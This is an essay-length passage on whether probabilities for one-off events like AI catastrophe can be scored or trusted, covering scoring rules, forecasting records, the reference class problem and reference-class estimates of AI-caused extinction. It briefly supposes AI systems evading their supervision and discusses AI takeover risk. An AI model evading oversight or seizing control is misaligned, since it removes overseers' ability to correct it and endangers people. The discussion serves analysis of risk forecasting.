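Knight suggested that a person's past judgments can serve as the reference class. If so, a forecaster's record on unrelated questions is some evidence of how reliable her forecast of an unprecedented event is. When she puts 5% on an AI catastrophe, a doubter can at least ask how accurate her forecasts of an election in Russia and a nuclear test in North Korea were. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe ways to make forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate, which makes sense only if someone can score those forecasts.

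### Scoring judgments about unrelated events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Suppose she has given 20% to 50 unrelated events. If she is well calibrated, about 10 of them happen, but luck moves the count, with a standard deviation of:

√(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

If a forecaster correctly gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about 10 should happen, though anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. If each event really had a 30% chance, the expected count would be 15. Fifty forecasts can therefore show that her 20% should have been 50%, but they give little evidence about whether it should have been 30%. The events also have to be fairly independent, because fifty questions about the course of one war are closer to one question than to fifty separate ones.

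A larger set of questions gives a more precise test of calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, which found that events happened at roughly the rate the platforms had forecast. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Belizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, writes that the probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated overall and still give probabilities that are too high on the questions that most resemble AI catastrophe.

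Calibration is also a low standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to a farmer. Scoring rules give credit for telling the wet days from the dry ones as well. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use the example of a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018:

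Assad goes: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16
Assad stays: (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36

Assad stayed, so this forecaster scored 0.36. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The rule gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 20% and says 20%, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 10% instead, it is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17. The expected penalty always rises by the square of the difference between the probability she believes and the one she reports, here 0.1² = 0.01.

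The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so it is never above zero and higher is better. The Assad forecast would score −0.51 if he left and −0.92 if he stayed. The two rules differ most on rare events. If one person calls an event 1% likely, another calls it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and just under 1, but their log scores are −4.6 and −13.8. Someone who had said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

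Scores can separate good forecasters from poor ones fairly quickly, but two good teams are harder to tell apart. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result doesn't show which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which was statistically significant.

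### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took that as favorable. Intelligence agencies have mostly kept using words instead of numbers, partly because many analysts think a number would suggest precision that doesn't exist. The objection appears in one standard textbook as a question: what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction?

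Friedman and colleagues tested whether the difference between a forecast of 60% and one of 70% is arbitrary. If it is, rounding it away shouldn't make forecasts less accurate, and if forecasters are overconfident, rounding might even make them more accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, moved every forecast to the middle of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three bands, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. Because forecasts on the same question aren't independent, they treated the questions, not the individual forecasts, as their sample.

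The table shows how much worse the scores became on average. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 terms from official US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| 7 equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 bands ("low", "moderate", "high" confidence) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| 2 bands ("we judge that" or not) | 31.4% | 562.0% |

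The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because they had so little error to begin with. If someone says 2% and the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.0004, and rounding her forecast to 25% raises that to 0.0625, over 150 times as much. Their median loss from rounding to two bands was smaller, at 142%. For everyone else, rounding to the seven official terms reduced accuracy very little, so a skeptic could fairly say that well-defined words do nearly as well as numbers for most people. Still, the best forecasters' finer distinctions clearly contained information. Neither education nor numeracy predicted who could make such distinctions, though an hour's training in probability helped.

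The forecasting record is good evidence that probabilities for one-off political events carry information, but it doesn't extend to AI catastrophe. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and the organizers chose only questions whose results a judge could check. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each about 9 percentage points wide. Disagreements about human extinction usually fall inside the lowest level. For example, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

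For ordinary forecasters, precision also helped least near the ends of the probability scale. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all of these forecasters' estimates below 14% to about 7%, scores on the typical question improved slightly.

### Forecasters F and G

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F reports it. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance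 of outscoring G with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

Their sums track only the powers of the 1% floor, which they call ε, and leave out constant factors. Putting the constants back changes one answer a good deal. G's floor matters only when the true probability p is below ε. For such an event, F's expected log score is higher than G's by:

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

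Averaged over all events, including the 99% where the two agree, that comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. A single log score has a variance of 1/4, because results are mostly luck even for someone who knows the true odds. A 95% chance of coming out ahead requires an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations, so each forecaster needs about:

2 × 1.645² × (1/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 2 billion forecasts

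The factor of 2 accounts for luck in both forecasters' scores. With the Brier score, the average gap between them is ε³/3 and the variance is about 0.039, so telling them apart would take about 2 trillion forecasts. The estimate of a hundred million was therefore about 20,000 times too low, and correcting it strengthens the argument.

The strange part of the set-up is that F and G answer different questions. Tournaments usually give everyone the same ones, and then most of the luck cancels. F and G get identical scores on 99% of events, and on the rest they share the same surprises. The average gap in log score is still ε²/4, but the variance of the gap is now also only about ε²/4. The number of forecasts needed falls to:

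1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score gives about 81,000 questions, far fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's figures of a hundred million or a trillion. At the Good Judgment Project's pace of 380 questions in four years, that would still take about 850 years.

Only about 1,080 of those 108,000 questions would concern events less likely than 1%, and about five of those events would happen. An organizer could therefore detect G's exaggeration with about 1,080 questions by asking only about rare events. If the true chances are far below 1%, even fewer would be enough. When G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happens, if he is right, is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

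G's forecasts of three hundred unlikely coups and bank failures could show that he inflates small chances in general, but not that he inflates the chance of an AI catastrophe. A person might be careful about coups but careless about AI, where history is much less of a guide. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take that prediction more seriously because of the record. A direct test would need hundreds of independent cases in which an AI catastrophe could happen, and no forecaster will ever have that many.

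Log scoring also has a practical problem at this end of the scale, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. In the Good Judgment Project data, 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues changed these to 1% and 99% before calculating log scores, so every forecaster has the same 1% floor as G.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the log score itself inflates estimates of extinction. Since it punishes underestimates so heavily, they say, a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end. But the score doesn't quite reward that. Suppose she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure. Her best report is the average:

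1/2 × 0.01% + 1/2 × 1% ≈ 0.5%

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend averaging, which makes this the number she should use if she has to act. It can look like exaggeration because it is fifty times the lower figure.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

The closest available record is of forecasts about AI, many of which have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more bullish than most, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic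 to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

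In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders were if anything slightly too optimistic. The pattern was similar in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given 2.3% to one of those outcomes, AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

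A habit that serves forecasters well elsewhere may explain some of this. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggested that people who forecast over short periods learn to expect slower change than seems likely, and that this could mislead them over longer periods. In the tournament, predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters across all 38 questions, but it failed on AI.

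The pattern is less uniform than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, although forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most people correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. Six years after an earlier survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right". Surveys of the same profession have gone from being about right to being wrong by decades on mathematics, so a good record in this field can stop being a reliable guide to later forecasts.

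A forecaster's measured record also depends on when it is scored. If 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 2030, and each has a true chance of 20%, about 20 will resolve "yes", perhaps ten of them by 2026. None can resolve "no" before 2030. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions in 2026 will see that all ten events happened and wrongly conclude that forecasts of 20% were far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found traces of this bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts. Only 35 of the 2,018 events had a due date still to come, but including them visibly changed the measured calibration.

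Todd published in October, when forecasts for the end of 2026 still had two months to run. Benchmarks that had already passed their forecasts counted as misses, while his own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high, was still open. Early scoring probably affected the Olympiad question too, since forecasters were predicting the year of a medal that might have taken much longer. Without that question, the averages rise only to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the underestimate remains.

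The experts' greater accuracy on AI is only weak evidence that their higher estimate of extinction risk is also closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, though thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, so it could have missed a modest link. Experts may also just expect more progress in their own field. On green hydrogen, their optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts forecast $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, and the actual price in 2024 was $7.50.

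### Capability is only part of the forecast

What forecasters can now check is how fast AI systems improve and how much money they earn. That bears on catastrophe through one factor in a product, the chance that very powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Take two people who both say 0.4% for this century, with invented figures behind them:

A: 10% × 4% = 0.4%
B: 80% × 0.5% = 0.4%

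If recent progress persuades A that powerful AI is 80% likely, A's estimate of catastrophe should rise to 3.2%, about where the median expert was. B already expected this and has no reason to change their estimate, unless faster progress leaves less time to prepare and so raises the 0.5% as well. So a record of underestimating AI is a good reason to ask a forecaster for both factors and to distrust a low total that depends on slow progress.

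No question in these comparisons tested the other factor, because none was about whether people would lose control of an AI system. Forecasters could test it by predicting how often developers will report a system evading its supervision next year, and judges could count the reports. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones like this but warn that making a question precise tends to remove what made it interesting. They accepted a Metaculus forecast of 96% for human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040 because the question was defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought it meant little for policy. Reports of evaded supervision would be more relevant, though even a hundred small incidents might be little evidence of whether people could recover from a large one.

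Forecasts about the effects of a pause are harder to score. A forecaster can give one probability of catastrophe if governments pause and another if they don't, but only one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will find out what would have happened under the other. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. Even a good answer to an "if" question may not show the effect of pausing. Governments might pause only after something had gone badly wrong, and the forecast for a world with a pause would then look worse for reasons unrelated to the pause itself.

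The institute's researchers have found a partial way around this. They use *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times from the same point. They can then see what the decision caused and score forecasts of its effects. A forecaster who does well will have a record on causal questions, but that record will come from a game whose rules stay fixed.

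## The reference class problem in general

Skill at *Freeciv*, or at forecasting elections, is evidence of skill at forecasting AI only if the questions are similar enough, and somebody has to decide which similarities count. Anyone who estimates a probability from past cases has to make the same decision. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who understood probability as frequency, gave the usual statement of the difficulty in 1949, which Devanesan (2023) quotes in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. To find the probability of an individual event, people must first put it in a class, but the event fits into many classes, "from which different probabilities will result".

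### John Smith goes to Madeira

John Venn illustrated the problem in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man called John Smith. Venn asked whether Smith, who is fifty, would live to sixty-one. If eight in ten men of fifty live that long, the answer seems to be 80%. But Smith may also have tuberculosis or come from a cold country, and each of these facts puts him in another class with its own death rate. In a second version, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer.

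Rules without exceptions don't cause this problem. If nobody with Smith's cancer lives five years, he won't live twenty, whatever his age or address. Rates allow exceptions, so all three rates can be correct and still support different conclusions about Smith.

Venn thought the reference class problem was mild when one class lies inside another, as men of thirty lie inside men, but serious when the classes only partly overlap. He imagined that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira get worse there, while nine in ten consumptives who move there get better. The two figures support opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go.

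Suppose, with invented numbers, that Madeira has had 1,000 English visitors and 1,000 consumptive visitors, and that 50 people belong to both groups.

| Visitors | Got worse | Got better |
|---|---|---|
| English (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Consumptive (1,000) | 100 | 900 |
| Both (50) | anywhere from 0 to 50 | the rest |

All 50 consumptive English visitors could have been among both the 900 English visitors and the 100 consumptives who got worse. All 50 could also have got better. The first two rows therefore allow any answer about people like Smith, from certain harm to certain benefit.

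The totals are more informative when the overlap is larger. If 200 people were both English and consumptive, at most 100 of them got worse, because only 100 consumptives did, and at most 100 got better, because only 100 English visitors did. So exactly half got worse. With an overlap of 150, the share who got worse would be between a third and two thirds.

This kind of arithmetic occasionally settles a case that looks hopeless. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use a legal puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he didn't pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we class him as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid,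 so at least one payer was a Canadian Scout, which means Alfred paid.

The first two rows of Smith's table don't give him this help. Venn noticed that an insurance company could manage without it by charging Smith either the English rate or the consumptive rate, since each is correct on average for its own group. But people like Smith would soon ask for the cheaper rate. If 25 of the 50 English consumptives got worse and all 50 registered as consumptives, 875 of the remaining 950 English customers would get worse, or 92%, and the company would have charged them for 90%.

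Smith goes to Madeira once, and Venn said that the statistics imply nothing about him as an individual. He added that this was also true when there was only one set of statistics. A single figure just made it easier to imagine that it belonged to Smith.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule, to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, is often good advice. The historian John Hope Franklin recalled a white woman at his Washington club who handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she may have reasoned from race. But every attendant wore a uniform, and she could see that Franklin didn't. She could have used the narrower class of black men at the club without uniforms, which included no attendants.

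The difficulty is deciding what counts as "reliable". Suppose that 30% of 10,000 visitors to Madeira got worse, but that 7 of the 12 consumptive Englishmen among them (58%) did. The 12 resemble Smith more closely, but chance alone can easily move a count of 7 by nearly two in either direction, which would put the rate at about 45% or 70%. Venn advised widening the class until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in resemblance. This is sensible, but resemblance is a matter of judgment, so two careful people can stop at different points.

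In the Madeira case, the rule fails even with perfect statistics on both classes. Neither "English visitors" nor "consumptive visitors" is the narrower class, because each contains people the other doesn't. Consumptive English visitors are a narrower class than both, but there is no data on them. Thorn reports in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that Reichenbach accepted that logic can't resolve this case and that the only remedy is to collect data on the overlap.

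If Venn had been forced to choose without that data, he would have treated Smith as a consumptive, because the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his birthplace does. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on what they know about how the disease works, which isn't in either set of statistics. People who understand the causes of something well may never notice that they have chosen a class.

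In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach (1938) argued that a probability for a single case means nothing unless it refers to a class, so he could not avoid choosing a class by saying that the probability belonged to an individual alone. If someone says that a die has a 5/6 chance of landing above 1, one throw can't show whether 5/6 was right or 3/4 would have been better. He thought that people can always construct a suitable class, even for history. When historians say Napoleon was probably ill at the battle of Leipzig, he took them to mean that chronicles of the kind that report the illness have usually proved accurate.

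That class is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. Someone else could ask how often commanders of Napoleon's age fell ill on campaign, and get a different number. Reichenbach showed that a class is always available, which is much easier than showing that one class is right. He also considered a patient's friend who hears a doctor's prognosis and protests that he is asking about this patient, not about other people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach found the protest natural but thought it failed.

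### Formulas for combining two classes

Later philosophers have looked for a way to draw a conclusion from overlapping classes without new data. Thorn gives the example of Robert, who lives in a building where 60% of the residents in south-facing apartments own a car, as do 40% of those on the third floor. Robert belongs to both groups, and nobody has counted the overlap.

Thorn takes every pair made of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own cars or neither does. Robert, paired with himself, must be one of these. If each group has 100 people, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of owners and 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of non-owners, so the chance that Robert owns a car comes out at 50%. With rates r and s, the general formula is:

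rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s))

Madeira's 90% and 10% also give 50%. But rates of 60% and 70% give 78%, which is higher than either. Thorn thinks this is right, because two separate signs of the same thing should be more convincing than one.

Two other proposals that Thorn discusses give different results. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would conclude only that the probability lies somewhere between the two rates. John Pollock also took into account how common the outcome is overall. With rates of 60% and 70%, the three approaches give:

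| Method | Probability for someone in both classes |
|---|---|
| Kyburg and Teng | between 60% and 70% |
| Thorn | 78% |
| Pollock, if 50% of everyone has the trait | 78% |
| Pollock, if 80% of everyone has the trait | 47% |

In the last row, 80% of everyone has the trait, so belonging to either class is evidence of not having it, and belonging to both pushes the probability below both rates. Strictly, Pollock's overall rate is the rate among all objects, and Thorn points out that most traits are either very rare or very common in so large a set. Hardly any objects own a gun, for instance. Extreme rates lead to peculiar results. If 1% of all objects have a trait, and half the members of each class have it, Pollock's formula gives 99% for someone in both classes. A smaller population, such as the adults of one city, would give a less extreme rate, but choosing that population raises the reference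 class problem again. Thorn's formula avoids this choice only by giving the answer that Pollock's gives when the overall rate is 50%, whatever the real rate is.

Thorn's method has a similar difficulty. Suppose the rates in the two classes are 75% and 25%. Pairs give 50%, but groups of three, with one person from the first class and two from the second, give 25%. He returns to 50% by using a still narrower class, in which the two people from the second class are the same person. Since someone could always propose larger groups, he also limits their size. He admits that he knows no direct argument for this limit, and defends it only on the ground that without something like it, every inference from a class to an individual would fail.

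He cautions that the formula's 50% is a credence for someone who knows nothing about the overlap, and that the real share of car owners among south-facing third-floor residents could be almost anything. The 50% is therefore a defensible starting point for a bet on Robert, but weak support for an irreversible decision.

### Why the other readings don't escape

Most people regard the reference class problem as a difficulty for the view that probability is frequency, and some consider it fatal. Hájek argues that every theory of probability that gives useful guidance has the same problem in some form.

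Laplace's method has the reference class problem because different lists of equally possible cases give different answers, as in the example of the cube factory. Choosing between the cubes' lengths, areas and volumes is like choosing between classes for Smith.

If probability is the support that evidence gives to a claim, "Smith is an English visitor" and "Smith is a consumptive visitor" support different forecasts. Even with all the evidence combined, somebody still has to say how strongly it supports a forecast, and the answer can depend on how they describe the evidence. Under Carnap's method, for example, seeing one red object raises the probability that the next is red from 1/2 to 2/3 if "red" is the language's only word for a property. If the language also has a word for an unrelated property, such as "round", the probability rises only to 3/5, even though the evidence about color is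 the same.

Probabilities understood as physical tendencies also face the reference class problem, at least when the tendencies belong to types of situation that can recur. Smith's voyage is an instance of both an Englishman going to Madeira and a consumptive going to Madeira, and these two types of situation have different tendencies. If the tendency belongs only to Smith's whole situation on that one day, there is no second tendency to conflict with it. Hájek objects that this version leaves it unclear what kind of thing the probability is and why anyone should let it guide them.

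For a radical subjectivist such as de Finetti, Smith's probability is whatever a person believes it to be, provided that the person's credences are coherent, so no reference class takes priority. But a person can be coherent and believe almost anything. Devanesan gives the example of being 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow and 1% sure that it won't. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories because they avoid the reference class problem by giving no advice.

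Subjectivists who want to rule out being confident that the sun will explode have to add a constraint on credences, which brings back the reference class problem. If credences should match frequencies, someone must choose the class in which to measure those frequencies. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a rational person matches her credence to the objective chance when she knows it. But on his account, working out the chance at a given time takes the complete history of the world up to then and a complete theory of chance, which nobody has.

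Smith could instead trust an expert, which works well when there is only one. Suppose that a lung specialist gives him an 80% chance of getting better in Madeira, and a doctor who has treated hundreds of English visitors there gives him 20%. Smith could average the two, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend, with more weight on the more credible expert. Giving three quarters of the weight to the specialist produces 65%, and giving it to the other doctor produces 35%. To choose the weights, Smith can ask which doctor has been right more often. The specialist has the better record with consumptives, and the other doctor has the better record with English visitors. Smith is both a consumptive and an English visitor, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing a reference class.

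Devanesan argues that doctors meet this problem constantly. A patient may belong to a population in which 3% have a heart attack within ten years, and also be diabetic, a smoker or an athlete. Jonathan Fuller had proposed treating an individual patient's risk as a credence, but Devanesan replies that this renames the number without helping a doctor find it. His hardest case is a patient who takes two drugs that researchers have tested only separately. The effects might add up, cancel out or do harm, and he says without evidence about the interaction "there is no credence to rationally adopt".

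That goes too far, since the doctor has to prescribe something. She might know that drugs of these two types rarely interact, or that the patient will die without treatment. Devanesan himself says that people couldn't safely leave the house if they couldn't form reasonably accurate credences about single cases. His example does show that a credence in such a case depends heavily on the doctor's general knowledge, which other doctors may not share.

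### Which probability is true, and which to act on

Hájek separates two problems that are easy to confuse. The metaphysical problem is which of the many probabilities is the true one, and the epistemological problem is which of them a person should use.

Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem rests on a mistaken assumption that Smith's getting better has a single unconditional probability, which the different classes are rival attempts to find. In his view, every probability is conditional. Smith's chance of getting better is 10% given that he is an English visitor and 90% given that he is a consumptive visitor. These figures are consistent, just as a town can be three miles from one village and nine from another, a comparison that Keynes used. Asking for the probability without any condition is like asking how far away the town is without saying from where.

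Textbooks define a conditional probability as one unconditional probability divided by another. Hájek instead treats conditional probabilities as basic. One advantage is that this allows for conditions with probability zero, where the division is undefined. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it lands exactly on the vertical line through the center is zero, but it still makes sense to ask how likely it is to be in the upper half given that it landed on that line.

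This weakens one argument for claim (a), that no such probability exists. A critic may say that an AI treaty has no probability because it belongs to no single reference class. If Hájek is right, that shows only that the treaty has no probability apart from some description of it, which is also true of house fires, heart attacks and dice. The critic would then also have to reject the probabilities insurers use.

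The epistemological problem remains, as Hájek concedes. Smith can accept that 10% and 90% are both correct and still not know whether to board the ship. In principle he should use the probability given everything he knows, but he has no count for the class defined by all that information. So an objector who gives up claim (a) can still argue (b), that the number isn't reliable, and lose little of practical importance.

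### Many predictions at once

Hospitals, insurers and courts now use statistical models that make thousands of individual predictions, each with its own reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert show that, with enough data, the arbitrariness in these predictions need not lead two equally good models to disagree about large numbers of people.

Suppose two models predict which patients will return to a hospital within 12 weeks. For 1,000 of its 10,000 patients, model A predicts 40% and model B 20%. The hospital can treat those 1,000 patients as a new reference class and count how many came back. Whatever the count, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more on average for that group. If 38% came back, the hospital raises model B's predictions for the group by 18 points, which lowers the model's average squared error over all patients by:

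0.1 × 0.18² ≈ 0.003

It then looks for another group on which the models differ and repeats the correction. Each correction reduces the error of at least one model, and since squared error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop. By then the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the models begin with a squared error of at most 0.1 and finish within 5 points of each other for 95% of people. That takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 past cases, leaving out constant factors. The number of cases needed doesn't grow with the amount of information recorded about each person, so the hospital can use as much detail as it likes.

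The paper says explicitly that this doesn't solve the problem for an individual. Smith may be among the 5% about whom the models still differ. Even where the models agree, their shared figure could be wrong, and a correct figure still describes a group. Suppose both models give a 30% chance of return to him and to 999 similar patients, and 300 of the 1,000 come back. Each of those 300 could have been certain to return, and each of the others certain not to. The method also assumes that future patients resemble past ones, so it is open to Kay's objection about processes that change.

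### An event with no companions

The hospital's method depends on having 1,000 patients about whom the models disagree. Two forecasting methods may likewise disagree about an AI treaty, with one giving a 20% chance that it will exist by 2030 and the other 45%, but there is only one treaty, so there is no group in which to count outcomes. Whether or not the treaty exists by 2030, the result will be compatible with both forecasts.

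Forecasters can reconcile the two methods on several hundred political questions that have already resolved, then apply the corrected versions to the treaty. This is worth doing because it would expose a method that is generally poor. But the corrections carry over only if the treaty is the same sort of question as the others, and deciding that it is means choosing a reference class.

One occurrence would help less than people might expect. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that a person who sees a shark for the first time, accompanied by a little pilot fish, should bet two to one that the next shark will have one too. He was using Laplace's rule that something that has happened on every one of m occasions has a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) of happening on the next, here 2/3. Venn asked what would count as the same thing happening again, such as whether the pilot fish must swim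 in front and at the same distance, and whether the ocean, the season and the species of shark matter. An observer would know which details vary after seeing a hundred sharks, but not after seeing one. In the same way, if the first AI that outperforms people at nearly everything turned out to be harmless, people would still disagree about whether the next one was a case of the same kind.

The problem is therefore not special to singular events, and it has little effect on many ordinary predictions. A throw of a die belongs to many classes, such as throws on Tuesdays or throws by left-handed people, but the frequency of sixes is about the same in all of them. Wooden and brick houses burn at different rates, but insurers have enough data on both to estimate each rate. Even large differences can be harmless if they don't affect the decision. If Madeira is worth the trip whenever the chance of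 improvement is above 50%, Smith can go whether the right figure is 60%, 70% or 90%. He has a problem only because his two figures, 10% and 90%, fall on opposite sides of 50%, and a doctor could help him by following a few hundred consumptive Englishmen.

The reference class problem is most serious when the candidate classes give probabilities on both sides of the threshold for changing the decision, and nobody can collect the data that would show which class to use. Advanced AI may well meet both conditions. People compare it with anything from earlier inventions to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and it will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can observe a large sample of first arrivals.

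## Reference classes proposed for AI catastrophe

People who worry about advanced AI often compare it to the arrival of humans among the other animals, while those who don't often compare it to earlier inventions that looked frightening but turned out to be harmless. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to turn such comparisons into numbers for a superhuman version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. He knew of no earlier attempt, called his own rough, and asked readers not to treat it as final.

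His reference classes give probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070. They give estimates from 5% to 60% for the share of present human resources that AI would come to control. The table gives his extinction figures for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Class | What he counted | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
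| Earlier threatening inventions | Inventions that ended humanity (none) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Cars, drugs and meat with serious defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and so on | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, is relevant only to the control of resources. The weighted mean for new species is over 1,200 times the one for other extinction threats, and Freitas-Groff trusts these two classes most.

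### From ten inventions to 4.5%

The step from count to probability is easiest to follow for the class of earlier inventions. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction, and grouped them into distinct categories. His result implies that there were ten categories, none of which ended humanity.

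Dividing 0 by 10 would give a probability of zero, which ten cases can't justify. He therefore used a standard correction that adds half a catastrophe and half a harmless case to the count:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 1) = 1/22 ≈ 4.5%

Laplace's rule adds one whole case of each kind, which gives 1/12, or 8.3%. If Freitas-Groff counts individual inventions instead of categories, his own figure falls by a factor of eight, to 0.5%, which implies 91 inventions. The probability therefore depends heavily on choices such as whether two kinds of bomb count as one invention or two.

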